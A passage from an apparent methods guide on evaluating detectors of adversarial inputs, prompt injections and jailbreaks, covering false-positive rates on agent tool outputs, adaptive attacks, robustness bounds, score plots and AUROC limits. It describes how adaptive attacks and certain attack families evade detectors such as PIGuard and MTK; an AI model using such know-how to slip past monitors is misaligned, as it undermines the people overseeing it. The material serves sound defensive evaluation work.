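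The surrounding text seems to matter more than the attack text. PIGuard's training data also include 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of these 53 texts and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine texts are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that training on the attack texts helped.

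Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation, since its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions and it leads on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no exact copies of text from any of the benchmarks in the training sources searched, but the search could have missed paraphrases. The explanation is less certain for the other thirteen detectors because their developers published too little for an audit.

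False-positive rates (FPRs) carried over between benchmarks better than detection rates did. The two agent benchmarks ranked the detectors by FPR in similar order (τ = 0.67). But FPRs on ordinary prose poorly predicted those on tool outputs. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of clean outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. To measure how often a detector will wrongly flag an agent's tool outputs, an evaluator has to collect clean outputs from that agent's own tools.

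The clean sample should therefore consist mainly of ordinary inputs from the intended use, with a separate group of difficult ones. For image detectors, the difficult group might contain blurred or heavily compressed photographs. For text detectors, it should contain harmless prompts that use words typical of attacks and others in unusual formats. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00, the most suspicious value possible, to a message that a password had been updated. It also flagged 24.6% of a sample of harmless software documentation, but only 5.6% of the same texts with the markup removed.

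The difficult group needs its own FPR, because the overall rate depends on how many difficult inputs the evaluator adds. If a detector flags 0.5% of ordinary inputs and 20% of difficult ones, its overall FPR is 0.9% when difficult inputs make up 2% of the sample and 10.3% when they make up half. Either figure applies to the deployed detector only if its traffic contains the same share of difficult inputs as the sample.

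The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one input. An agent usually calls several tools per task, and a single false alarm can stop the task. PIGuard had a false positive rate of 29.5% per tool output, and false alarms at that rate would have stopped 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks.

### Attack families and failed attacks

A single detection rate over all attack families also depends on the mix. At an FPR of 1% on BIPIA, Sheltron catches 88% of the attacks in one of the benchmark's groups and 16% in another. The combined detection rate would be 52% with equal numbers from these two groups, and 70% with three times as many from the first. An attacker can choose the family that works best, so the lowest detection rate for any family matters more than the average.

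It can be hard to guess in advance which families of attack a detector will miss. Almost every detector in Liu's comparison missed most injections that ask the model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of them, the next best detector 39%, and all others at most 20%. AgentDojo contains no such attacks, since all its injections ask the agent to take a consequential action, so a detector's AgentDojo result is no evidence of how well it catches them.

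Failed attacks also need their own group, because many detectors respond to the consequences of an attack and a failed attack has none. MirrorCheck (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024), for example, generates a new image from a model's caption of the input image and compares the two images. The paper notes that if a small change to the input leaves the caption accurate, the new image still resembles the input and the similarity stays high. The failed attack then scores like a clean image, and letting it pass does no harm as long as the model handles it correctly.

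Mixing failed and successful attacks can even reverse a comparison. In this invented example, two detectors face the same 1,000 attempts:

| | Attempts | Flagged by detector A | Flagged by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 600 | 570 | 300 |
| Failed attacks | 400 | 8 | 390 |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 578 | 690 |

Detector B has the higher overall detection rate, 69% against 58%. But it misses 300 attacks that fool the model, while detector A misses 30. This could happen if the failed attacks are crude and distort the input heavily without making the model answer wrongly.

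Deleting the failed attacks would hide how often the attack method works, and an operator may want to flag them anyway, for instance to suspend the account that sent them. It is better to report both successful and failed attacks, along with the share of all attempts that fooled the model and passed the detector. The evaluator needs to define success before the test starts, because making a classifier name any wrong object is easier than making it name a particular one. Liu's method cannot record success because no language model reads the tool outputs during the replay. Its detection rates therefore cover every injected output, whether or not an agent would have obeyed it.

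### Why fixed attacks do not bound adaptive ones

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to manipulate its score as well as fool the model. The scores of existing attacks, however many families they cover, don't show how low the detection rate can fall against an adaptive attack.

An attacker may be able to make many adversarial inputs from one clean original, for example any image that fools the model and differs from the original by no more than some fixed amount. A fixed attack produces one of them. An attacker who knows that the detector flags low scores will look for the one with the highest score, which is at least as high as the score of the fixed attack's input. For the originals on which the fixed attack succeeds, the best possible attack therefore leaves at most as many inputs below any threshold as the fixed attack does. The TPR measured with the fixed attack is an upper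 bound on the TPR against the best attack, which could be as low as zero. The FPR stays the same, because the attacker does not change the clean inputs.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Many of the methods also failed to detect attacks made without knowledge of the detector.

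### What a strong detection claim implies

Readers can use a theorem to judge a claim of robust detection before anyone has found an attack that breaks the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a detector that withstands all changes up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands all changes up to ε/2, though the conversion takes an enormous amount of computation.

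In this result, the detector and the classifier it protects form one system, which either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε on a clean input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within distance ε of x, either rejects that input or labels it correctly. The system therefore doesn't have to reject a failed attack, since the classifier still labels that input correctly.

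The new classifier has no option to reject. It receives an input z, which an attacker has made by changing x by at most ε/2, and works as follows:

1. Run the original system on z. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the system does not reject, and output the label of that input.

If the original system is robust on x, the search always finds an input the system accepts, because the system accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of z. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so the input is at most ε from x. The system is robust up to that distance and accepts the input, so its label must be correct. The same reasoning applies to a label given in the first step, so the new classifier correctly labels every z within ε/2 of x.

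Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. The search in the second step is far too slow for practical use with a neural network, but it needs no training data beyond what the detector already used.

To apply the theorem to a published detector, a reader needs its FPR and TPR at one threshold and the ordinary error rate of the classifier it protects. The share of inputs on which the whole system fails is at most

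FPR + (1 − TPR) + classifier error

if the TPR really holds for the worst attack of the stated size. One detector for CIFAR-10 came with an FPR of at most 20%, a TPR of at least 81% and a classifier error of 5%, for attacks up to a Euclidean distance of 4. The system would then be robust on at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% of the images, and the theorem would turn it into a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% there. A single AUROC does not allow this calculation, because it doesn't fix an FPR and a TPR at any one threshold.

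Tramèr did the same for 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, although none of the papers reported such a breakthrough. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the evaluations used only fixed attacks. Others used adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones.

The claims could still be true if a classifier with unlimited computing time could be much more robust than today's. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of training data rather than computation. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees also closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier was robust on 39% of images when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, and a guaranteed detector reached 37% when the limit was doubled to 8/255.

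The comparison figures date from around 2021, so anyone applying the test today should look up the current best classifier for the same data and distance measure. The proof also requires a distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjoining pixels changed, does not meet this requirement. For jailbreak prompts, an evaluator would first have to specify what distance between prompts limits the attacker.

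### Checking that the attack is strong enough

When an adaptive attack fails, either the detector is robust or the attack is too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test to tell the two apart. The test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the evaluation's attack finds one.

For each clean image, the tester draws random images that differ from it by less than the permitted amount, and one or more "planted" images that differ by exactly that amount. The tester keeps the layers that compute the embedding and replaces only the last step with a new two-class classifier, which puts the planted images in a different class from the clean image and its close neighbours. Because the planted images lie within the attacker's limits, a working attack should find one of them or something equivalent. The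 test score is the share of clean images for which the attack does so, and the pass mark is 0.95. The tester also tries random changes, because the test is too easy if they can pass it.

A system with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted image, so the attack has to fool the classifier without being flagged. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass if the detector rarely flags anything in this artificial task. The inverted version therefore uses a planted image that the detector flags, and the attack has to find an input that both changes the class and gets flagged. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

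Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, three of which used detectors, and 11 of the evaluations failed. For one of the detectors, the original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 in the regular version of the test and 0.63 in the inverted version. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the share of images on which the defence held from the published 99% to below 12%.

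A failed test means that the evaluation cannot support the claim that the detector is strong, but the detector is not necessarily weak. Passing does not prove robustness, since two flawed evaluations passed, one of them because the attack itself worked and the flaw was that the evaluation had given it the wrong target labels. The published version of the test assumes that the classifier's last step is linear, so people evaluating other designs have to build their own planted examples.

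### MirrorCheck under adaptive attack

MirrorCheck's results under adaptive attack show how much such figures can depend on the details of the test. The detector uses networks called encoders to turn the two pictures into vectors. For each image, it makes new random choices, including which encoders to use and how much random noise to add to those encoders. Fares and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the system except for these choices. Detection accuracy was near 95% with three encoders and low or medium noise, and above 98% with seven or more encoders at every noise level. At the highest noise level, it rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten.

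This test used ten pairs of an image and an attack target, too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Suppose a detector catches all ten attacks. If its true detection rate is p, the probability of that result is p¹⁰. The usual 95% interval excludes values of p for which this probability is below 2.5%. Since 0.69¹⁰ is about 0.025, ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. Fares and colleagues averaged over three runs with different random seeds, but repeating the test on the same ten pairs doesn't show how the detector would do on other images. To raise the lower limit to 95%, a detector would have to catch 72 independent attacks without a miss, and 368 for a limit of 99%.

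Fares and colleagues ran a second adaptive test with a different attack objective, varying how many of the detector's encoders the attacker knew. Accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 overall. When the attacker knew all the encoders, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 for the basic detector and from 0.50 to 0.85 for the version with random noise. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, 0.50 is no better than guessing, though they describe accuracy as still high when the attacker knows every encoder. Every value in the table is a multiple of 0.05, which is consistent with each being based on about 20 images.

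The two tests used different attacks and different detector settings, so the lower results don't refute the higher ones. But given the lower results, we can't quote 98% as MirrorCheck's accuracy against adaptive attacks in general. A planted-example test could help show whether the attack in the first test was strong enough.

Some of the adaptive attacks may also have failed against the captioning model. Fares and colleagues measured how closely the model's captions matched the captions the attacker wanted. The average similarity was 0.73 for an ordinary attack and between 0.60 and 0.67 for the adaptive ones. They interpret the drop as a sign of robustness, which may well be right if evading the detector makes it harder to control the caption. But the accuracy figures combine attacks that reached their target with attacks that did not. Recording whether each attack succeeded would show how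 many of the undetected images did any harm.

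## Drawing the two score distributions

Once every input has a score, the evaluator can plot the distributions of clean and adversarial scores and see where they overlap. The usual plot is a histogram, which divides the scale into intervals called bins and shows the share of scores in each bin as a bar.

### A histogram that shows separability

1. Put both populations on one horizontal axis and use the same bin edges for both.
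2. Divide each population's counts by its own total, so that each set of bars adds up to 100%.
3. State how many clean inputs and how many attacks the plot contains, and from how many different originals the attacks come.
4. Draw the threshold as a vertical line and put a bin edge on it, so that no bar straddles the line.
5. Draw one panel per attack family, with the same axes and the same clean bars in each.

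Biometrics testers have long drawn such plots. For a face or fingerprint system, they plot "genuine" scores, from comparing two samples of the same person, against "impostor" scores, from comparing samples of different people. One test by the US standards institute, NIST (2017), had roughly 10,000 genuine and 10 billion impostor comparisons. On an axis of raw counts, the genuine bars would have to be about a million times taller to be comparable with the impostor bars. Raw counts also mislead when the imbalance is smaller. With 5,000 clean inputs and 200 attacks, a bar for half of all attacks is only as tall as a bar for 2% of the clean inputs.

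Testers also split each population into groups. A later report, NIST (2018), examines how the genuine and impostor distributions each vary with people's age and place of birth. The equivalent for a detector is to plot each attack family and the difficult clean inputs separately, because a family that the detector misses may look like a slight bulge in a pooled histogram.

A raw score means little without these distributions. Grother, in slides on NIST's face-recognition benchmarks, gives four algorithms' scores for photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm returned 6803.72 and another 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one impostor comparison in two million scores that high. An algorithm from 2014 returned 2521, but this was a failed match. For this reason, the international standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and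 reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2021) advises testers to consider rescaling scores before plotting them. For detectors, testers can replace each score with the share of clean inputs that score lower. A threshold of 0.01 then gives an FPR of about 1% for every detector.

The standard does not cover deliberate attacks, and the impostors in the 2017 test were just other people, paired without regard to sex or age. Evaluators can use the plots from biometrics, but an adversary may produce scores that these impostors would not.

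### How wide the bins should be

Wide bins can hide how the scores inside a bin overlap. Suppose two detectors have identical histograms with bins 0.2 wide. For both, 40% of the attacks score between 0.2 and 0.4. The other 60% score between 0.4 and 0.6, as do 3% of the clean inputs, and all remaining clean inputs score higher. Splitting the shared bin into four shows a difference:

| Score | A: clean | A: attacks | B: clean | B: attacks |
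|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.45 | 0% | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.45–0.50 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.50–0.55 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.55–0.60 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With a threshold of 0.55, detector A catches every attack and raises no false alarms. Detector B cannot catch any attack in this bin without also flagging the 3% of clean inputs that score lower than those attacks. If the operator allows a false positive rate of 1%, detector B catches only the 40% of attacks that score below 0.4.

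Very narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance determines much of each bar's height. A bin that should hold four inputs on average will hold anything from one to seven in about 93% of samples. A common guideline, the Freedman-Diaconis rule, sets the width to twice the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the scores) divided by the cube root of the number of scores. For 1,000 normally distributed scores with an SD of 0.10, that gives a width of 0.027. The rule is meant to show the distribution as a whole, but a detector's false alarms all come from one end of it. Redrawing the plot with half the width and with double the width is a useful check. If a gap or a second peak disappears, the evaluator should look at the individual scores before claiming it exists.

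### Making the clean tail visible

At an FPR of 1%, the threshold depends on the lowest-scoring 1% of the clean inputs, which are hard to see on a linear vertical axis. In a plot 10 cm tall whose highest bar stands for 20% of the clean inputs, a bar for 0.2% is 1 mm high. Five such bars below the threshold make up an FPR of 1%, yet a reader would hardly notice them.

On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold increase takes up the same height. If the axis runs from 0.01% to 100% over the same 10 cm, the bar for 0.2% is 3.3 cm high and the bar for 20% is 8.3 cm. ISO/IEC recommend against linear axes for error rates that span several orders of magnitude. Their advice is for plots of two error rates against each other, but it applies to a histogram's tail for the same reason. However, readers can't judge shares by comparing areas on a logarithmic axis, and empty bins can't be plotted because zero has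 no logarithm. The axis should start just below the share that one input represents, which is 0.1% for a sample of 1,000.

Testers should also check the lowest clean scores individually. ISO/IEC ask testers to check outliers for labelling errors and to document every score they remove. An input labelled clean that has an extremely low score may be a mislabelled attack. If it is an ordinary blurred photograph, it has to stay, because removing it would understate the FPR.

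A cumulative plot needs no bins. Each population's curve goes through its sorted scores and rises by 1/n at each one, where n is the number of inputs in that population. At any threshold, the clean curve gives the FPR and the attack curve gives the TPR.

In the earlier example, clean and attack scores are normally distributed with means of 0.70 and 0.40 and an SD of 0.10. A vertical line at 0.55 meets the clean curve at 6.7% and the attack curve at 93.3%. Readers can also start from the false alarm rate they will accept. From 1% on the vertical axis, they go across to the clean curve, read the threshold of 0.467 below that point, and find a TPR of 75% on the attack curve above it. J is the largest vertical distance between the curves.

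NIST plots the false match rate against the threshold in the same way, so that installers of face-recognition systems can pick the threshold for a target rate. With a logarithmic vertical axis, an FPR of 0.1% is as easy to read as one of 10%. Clusters are harder to spot in a cumulative plot, where they appear as steep stretches of the curve instead of peaks, so it is best to publish the histogram as well.

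### What smooth curves, boxes and bars leave out

Plotting software can often draw a smooth density curve instead of a histogram. It replaces each score with a small bell curve and adds these curves together. The standard deviation of each bell curve, called the bandwidth, controls how smooth the result is.

A cosine can't exceed 1, but the software usually doesn't apply that limit when it smooths the scores. If a clean input scores 0.99 and the bandwidth is 0.02, 31% of the bell curve centered on that score lies above 1. Cutting the plot off at 1 hides the impossible scores, but the visible curve then accounts for less than 100% of the inputs.

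Smoothing also widens narrow clusters. Suppose the clean scores cluster around 0.95 and the attack scores around 0.90, each with an SD of 0.005. The means are ten SDs apart, so the scores almost never overlap. With a bandwidth of 0.03, each curve has an SD of √(0.005² + 0.03²) = 0.0304, and the two curves share 41% of their area. The plot would suggest a poor detector even though the scores allow a nearly perfect one. Violin plots, which draw a density curve and its mirror image, have the same faults.

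Box plots reduce a distribution to a box from the first to the third quartile, a line at the median, and whiskers that extend to the farthest scores within 1.5 interquartile ranges of the box. Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017), in *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, showed that different distributions can have the same box plot. Their program steers data towards a target pattern by slightly moving a few randomly chosen points at a time, and keeps each change only if the chosen statistics stay the same. Starting from a normal distribution, it produced five others with an identical box plot, including one with the data pushed to one side and others with the data pushed towards the edges. It also turned a scatter plot in the shape of a dinosaur into a series of quite different pictures, all with the same means, SDs and correlation to two decimal places.

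It is also hard to judge false alarms from the whiskers. With normally distributed scores, they extend to about 2.7 SDs from the mean, and only 0.35% of the scores lie below the lower one. The 1% point is somewhere along the lower whisker, unmarked.

Bar graphs of averages show even less, and they are common. Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, examined 703 research articles from leading physiology journals and found that 85.6% contained at least one bar graph and 8.0% at least one histogram. To show what the bars can conceal, they plotted four datasets with nearly the same means and standard errors. In one, the two groups overlap substantially, while in another a single outlier causes the apparent difference.

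Most of the articles with bar graphs used error bars to show the standard error, not the SD. These error bars shrink as the sample grows, even if the scores are just as spread out. In the earlier example with averages of 0.70 and 0.40 and an SD of 0.15, the standard error of each average is 0.005 with 1,000 inputs per group. The graph would show two bars of very different heights with barely visible error bars, although this detector misses most attacks at an FPR of 1%.

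Weissgerber and colleagues counted graphs and did not test readers, so their review is evidence that authors leave out the distributions, but it doesn't measure how often readers draw the wrong conclusion. For *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics*, Riedel, Schulz and colleagues (2022) screened 227,998 articles with an image-recognition program and found that the habit persists. In 2020, the share of articles with bar graphs of continuous data ranged from 4% to 58%, depending on the field. They recommend histograms, box plots or violin plots for large datasets. For detector scores, the histogram is the safest of these because box plots and violin plots can hide features of the distribution.

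### Plotting pairs

If every attacked input has a clean original, the evaluator can also plot the change in score for each pair. This shows whether an attack lowers all scores a little or some scores a lot, which two separate histograms cannot show. Weissgerber and colleagues give an example of physiology datasets with nearly identical bar graphs. In one, every subject had a higher value in the second condition, while in another, only some subjects seemed to respond.

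Because a detector in use never sees the clean original, even a consistent change within pairs does not mean that one threshold will work for all inputs. Suppose three clean inputs score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and an attack lowers each score by exactly 0.1, to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A plot of the differences would have all three points at −0.1, with no spread at all, yet no threshold separates the two groups:

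| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.55 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.85 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

No threshold gives a TPR that exceeds the FPR by more than 1/3. To catch the attack that scores 0.8, the detector must also flag two of the three clean inputs. The drop of 0.1 is smaller than the differences between the clean inputs' scores, and subtracting within pairs removes those differences from the plot.

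The same can happen in a large sample. If the clean and attacked scores each have an SD of 0.15 and the correlation between them is 0.95, the SD of the differences is 0.15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) = 0.047. If the scores are also normally distributed and drop by 0.1 on average, about 98% of inputs score lower after the attack, but a random clean input scores higher than a random attacked one only 68% of the time.

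A scatter plot of the pairs can show both the score changes and the detector's errors. The horizontal axis gives the clean score, the vertical axis gives the attacked score, and the threshold appears as a vertical line and a horizontal line. Inputs whose score fell lie below the diagonal. The detector catches attacks below the horizontal line and raises false alarms for clean inputs to the left of the vertical line. In the example with three inputs, all the points lie below the diagonal, but no threshold does well at both catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

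### Putting a number on the overlap

The overlap coefficient is the area that the two histograms share. For each bin, take the smaller of the clean share and the attack share, then add these up over all bins:

OVL = Σ min(clean share, attack share)

The overlap coefficient (OVL) is 0 if no bin contains both clean and adversarial inputs and 1 if the two histograms are identical. The total variation distance between the histograms is TV = 1 − OVL.

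The lowest possible balanced error is (1 − TV)/2, or half the overlap coefficient (OVL). Balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy, equals (1 − (TPR − FPR))/2, so it is lowest when TPR − FPR is largest. For any rule that flags some bins and passes the others, TPR − FPR is the sum of attack share minus clean share over the flagged bins. This sum is largest when the rule flags exactly the bins where the attack share is larger. In each of those bins, the difference is the part of the attack bar that the clean bar does not cover, and these parts add up to 1 − OVL, or TV.

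A single threshold reaches this minimum if the attack bars are at least as high as the clean bars everywhere below some score and no higher anywhere above it. J then equals TV. Two normal curves with different SDs cross twice, so a single threshold can't reach the minimum, though it often comes close. For example, if clean scores have a mean of 0.70 and an SD of 0.05, and adversarial scores have a mean of 0.40 and an SD of 0.20, the best single threshold has a balanced error of 9.1%. Also flagging scores above 0.84 lowers this to 8.5%. The gap is far larger when attacks lie on both sides of the clean scores, as in the earlier example of split attacks.

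OVL and TV weight false alarms and missed attacks equally and don't show where on the scale the overlap lies. Suppose two detectors both have an overlap coefficient of 20%. With the first, 80% of the attacks score below every clean input and the other 20% are distributed like the clean inputs, so it catches just over 80% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. With the second, 80% of the clean inputs score above every attack and the other 20% are distributed like the attacks. Any threshold that catches some share of the attacks then flags the same share of this clean group, so an FPR of 1% allows a TPR of only 5%. Both detectors have a TV of 0.8 and a lowest balanced error of 10%, but their histograms would look very different.

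The overlap coefficient also depends on the bin width. In the earlier example of detectors A and B, the overlap is 3% with wide bins and 0 with narrow ones. If the bins are so narrow that each contains a single score, the overlap is 0 for any detector, however bad. The coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the bin width. The evaluator can read J from the cumulative curves, which don't need bins.

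### Two published plots

Yin and colleagues plot the distances for clean and attacked product images at four attack strengths and conclude that their network has separated the two groups. At their threshold of 0.2, accuracy on these images was 88.3% for the weakest attack and 96.6% for the second strongest. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 96.6% accuracy means that the FPR and the miss rate add up to 6.8%, so the FPR is at most 6.8%. For the weakest attack, the two rates add up to 23.5%. If both tests used the same clean images, the FPR was the same, so the detector missed at least 16.7% of the weakest attacks. Either the distances overlap at that strength or 0.2 is a poor threshold for it. Printing both rates in each panel would have made the high miss rate easy to see.

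Lee and colleagues give more detail in a plot for the first of their two checks, which looks for queries that resemble earlier ones. The check cuts each image into small windows, picks some at random, and counts how many match windows from previous queries. Here, a high count is suspicious. The plot has one panel for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It covers 10,000 queries: 2,000 stills from camera footage, 5,000 unrelated images and 3,000 attack queries.

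Keeping the two harmless categories apart is a good decision. In a later test with default settings, Blacklight, the older detector, flagged all 100 sequences of camera stills on CIFAR-10 and none of the 100 sequences of randomly chosen images.

Wide bins can hide the threshold between passed and flagged queries. On CIFAR-10, the check flags a query if more than 33 of its 45 windows match, but on ImageNet it does so if more than 7 of 75 match. With bins ten counts wide, an ImageNet query with three matches and one with nine would fall in the same bar, although the check passes the first and flags the second. Bins one count wide are the natural choice because the counts are whole numbers, which a smooth curve would blur.

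The 3,000 attack queries are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent queries would be. They come from ten runs of 300 queries each, so one unusual run would supply a tenth of the data in the attack bars. The first query of each run has no earlier version to match, so it should score like an unrelated image. All ten runs use the Square Attack, a choice Lee and colleagues call arbitrary. They later test the thresholds on four other attacks and report high detection rates, but the plot doesn't show how close those attacks' counts come to the thresholds.

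The first check deliberately passes many harmless queries on to the second, so a false alarm in this plot is not necessarily a false alarm of the whole system. In the later test, the complete system flagged none of the 300 harmless sequences on either collection, including the camera stills.

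## Drawing and reading the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve combines the two curves of a cumulative plot into one, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. Each threshold becomes one point, but the plot no longer shows the threshold values.

### Twenty scores by hand

Suppose an evaluator has scored ten clean inputs and ten attacks:

- Clean: 0.52, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78, 0.80, 0.84, 0.88
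- Adversarial: 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.55, 0.63, 0.68, 0.74

Flach (2007) gives a quick way to draw the curve, which begins by sorting all the inputs from most to least suspicious, here from the lowest score to the highest. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is below every score and the detector flags nothing. In sorted order, each attack moves the curve up by 1 divided by the number of attacks, and each clean input moves it right by 1 divided by the number of clean inputs. Every step in this example is 0.1 because there are 10 attacks and 10 clean inputs.

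The six lowest scores belong to attacks, so the curve first rises straight to 0.6. The clean input at 0.52 moves it one step to the right, and the attack at 0.55 moves it up to 0.7. Clean inputs and attacks then alternate until the attack at 0.68. Two more clean inputs follow before the last attack, at 0.74, brings the curve to the top edge. The remaining five clean inputs take it to the top right corner.

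| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Clean inputs flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.69 | 9 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.745 | 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the first four rows, the TPR exceeds the FPR by 0.6, so J is 0.6 both for a threshold that flags no clean inputs and for one that flags three in ten.

The AUROC is the area under this curve, and it equals the fraction of clean-attack pairs in which the clean input scores higher. Ten clean inputs and ten attacks form 100 pairs. All ten clean inputs score higher than each of the six lowest attacks, which gives 60 pairs. Nine clean inputs score above the attack at 0.55, eight above the one at 0.63, seven above the one at 0.68 and five above the one at 0.74. The total is 60 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 5 = 89, so the AUROC is 0.89.

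The area gives the same answer because each clean input adds a column that is 0.1 wide and as high as the share of attacks that score lower than that input. From left to right, the heights are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and then 1.0 for the remaining five columns. The heights add up to 8.9, so the area is 8.9 × 0.1 = 0.89.

If a clean input and an attack have the same score, no threshold can flag one without the other, so under Flach's rule the curve moves diagonally. This puts half of that pair's area under the curve, so a tie counts as half a pair. For example, if the lowest clean score were 0.55 instead of 0.52, the AUROC would be 0.895. Some papers use a formula that gives ties no credit. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025) counts a pair only if the anomalous sample has the strictly higher anomaly score. A detector that gave every input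 the same score would have an AUROC of 0 by that formula and 0.5 with half-counted ties. The difference matters for coarse scores, such as a language model's rating from 1 to 10, but hardly at all for cosines with many decimals.

### What the curve keeps of the two distributions

Each histogram bin corresponds to a piece of the ROC curve. If a bin contains 2% of the clean inputs and 30% of the attacks, the curve moves 0.02 to the right and 0.30 up as the threshold crosses that bin. The curve is steep where scores are much more common among attacks than among clean inputs, and flat where they are much less common.

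The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves both the curve and its area unchanged (*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, 2019). Squaring all twenty scores, for example, would give the same curve. This makes it possible to compare a detector that returns cosines with one that returns counts or distances.

However, the ROC curve does not show how far apart the scores are. Suppose the six lowest attacks all scored 0.51 instead of between 0.25 and 0.49. They would still score below every clean input, so the ROC curve would be the same, with an AUROC of 0.89. But a threshold of 0.50 would catch no attacks instead of six. The six attacks would also be very close to the lowest clean score. If an attacker could raise every attack score by 0.02, these six would score 0.53, and the TPR at an FPR of 0 would drop from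 0.6 to 0. With the original scores, the same shift would leave it at 0.6. Evaluators therefore need the histogram as well as the curve to see how far attacks are from the threshold.

### Why a high AUROC is compatible with few detections

*A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* points out that the AUROC equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. Only a hundredth of that range matters to an operator who can accept an FPR of at most 1%.

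It follows that an AUROC guarantees surprisingly little. Let t be the TPR at an FPR of α. The curve never falls as the FPR increases, so its height is at most t up to α and at most 1 after that. The area is then at most αt + (1 − α), which we can rearrange to

t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / α

A negative result means that there is no guarantee. Here is the smallest possible TPR for some high AUROCs:

| AUROC | Guaranteed TPR at 5% FPR | Guaranteed TPR at 1% FPR |
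|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Dhaliwal and Shintre report AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on handwritten digits against attackers who knew everything about the detector and did not have to distort the image heavily. An AUROC of 0.96 guarantees that the detector catches at least half of the attacks only if the operator accepts an FPR of 8%. With an AUROC of 0.87, that FPR rises to 26%. The actual detection rates may be much better, but the AUROC alone doesn't show whether they are.

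### A test of jailbreak detectors on twelve attack families

Real detectors can come close to this worst case. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a language model's internals to look for jailbreaks. MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) compares a prompt's representation at each layer with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal representations, and the fourth detector, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on such representations. The paper also tested a baseline, windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable a prompt's wording is, one stretch of text at a time.

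They ran all five on four small chat models, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, with twelve families of published jailbreaks. The benign prompts came from real users of a chatbot. All five detectors flag high scores. The results for Llama-3 include those for SAA, a family of attacks that adds a fixed template and an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. The FPRs in the column headings are the ones the thresholds were meant to give:

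| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR at 1% FPR | Mean TPR at 5% FPR | AUROC on SAA | TPR on SAA at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 0.174 | 0.742 | 0.918 | 0.002 |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 0.200 | 0.646 | 0.832 | 0.008 |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 0.416 | 0.683 | 0.586 | 0.000 |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 0.160 | 0.233 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.000 |

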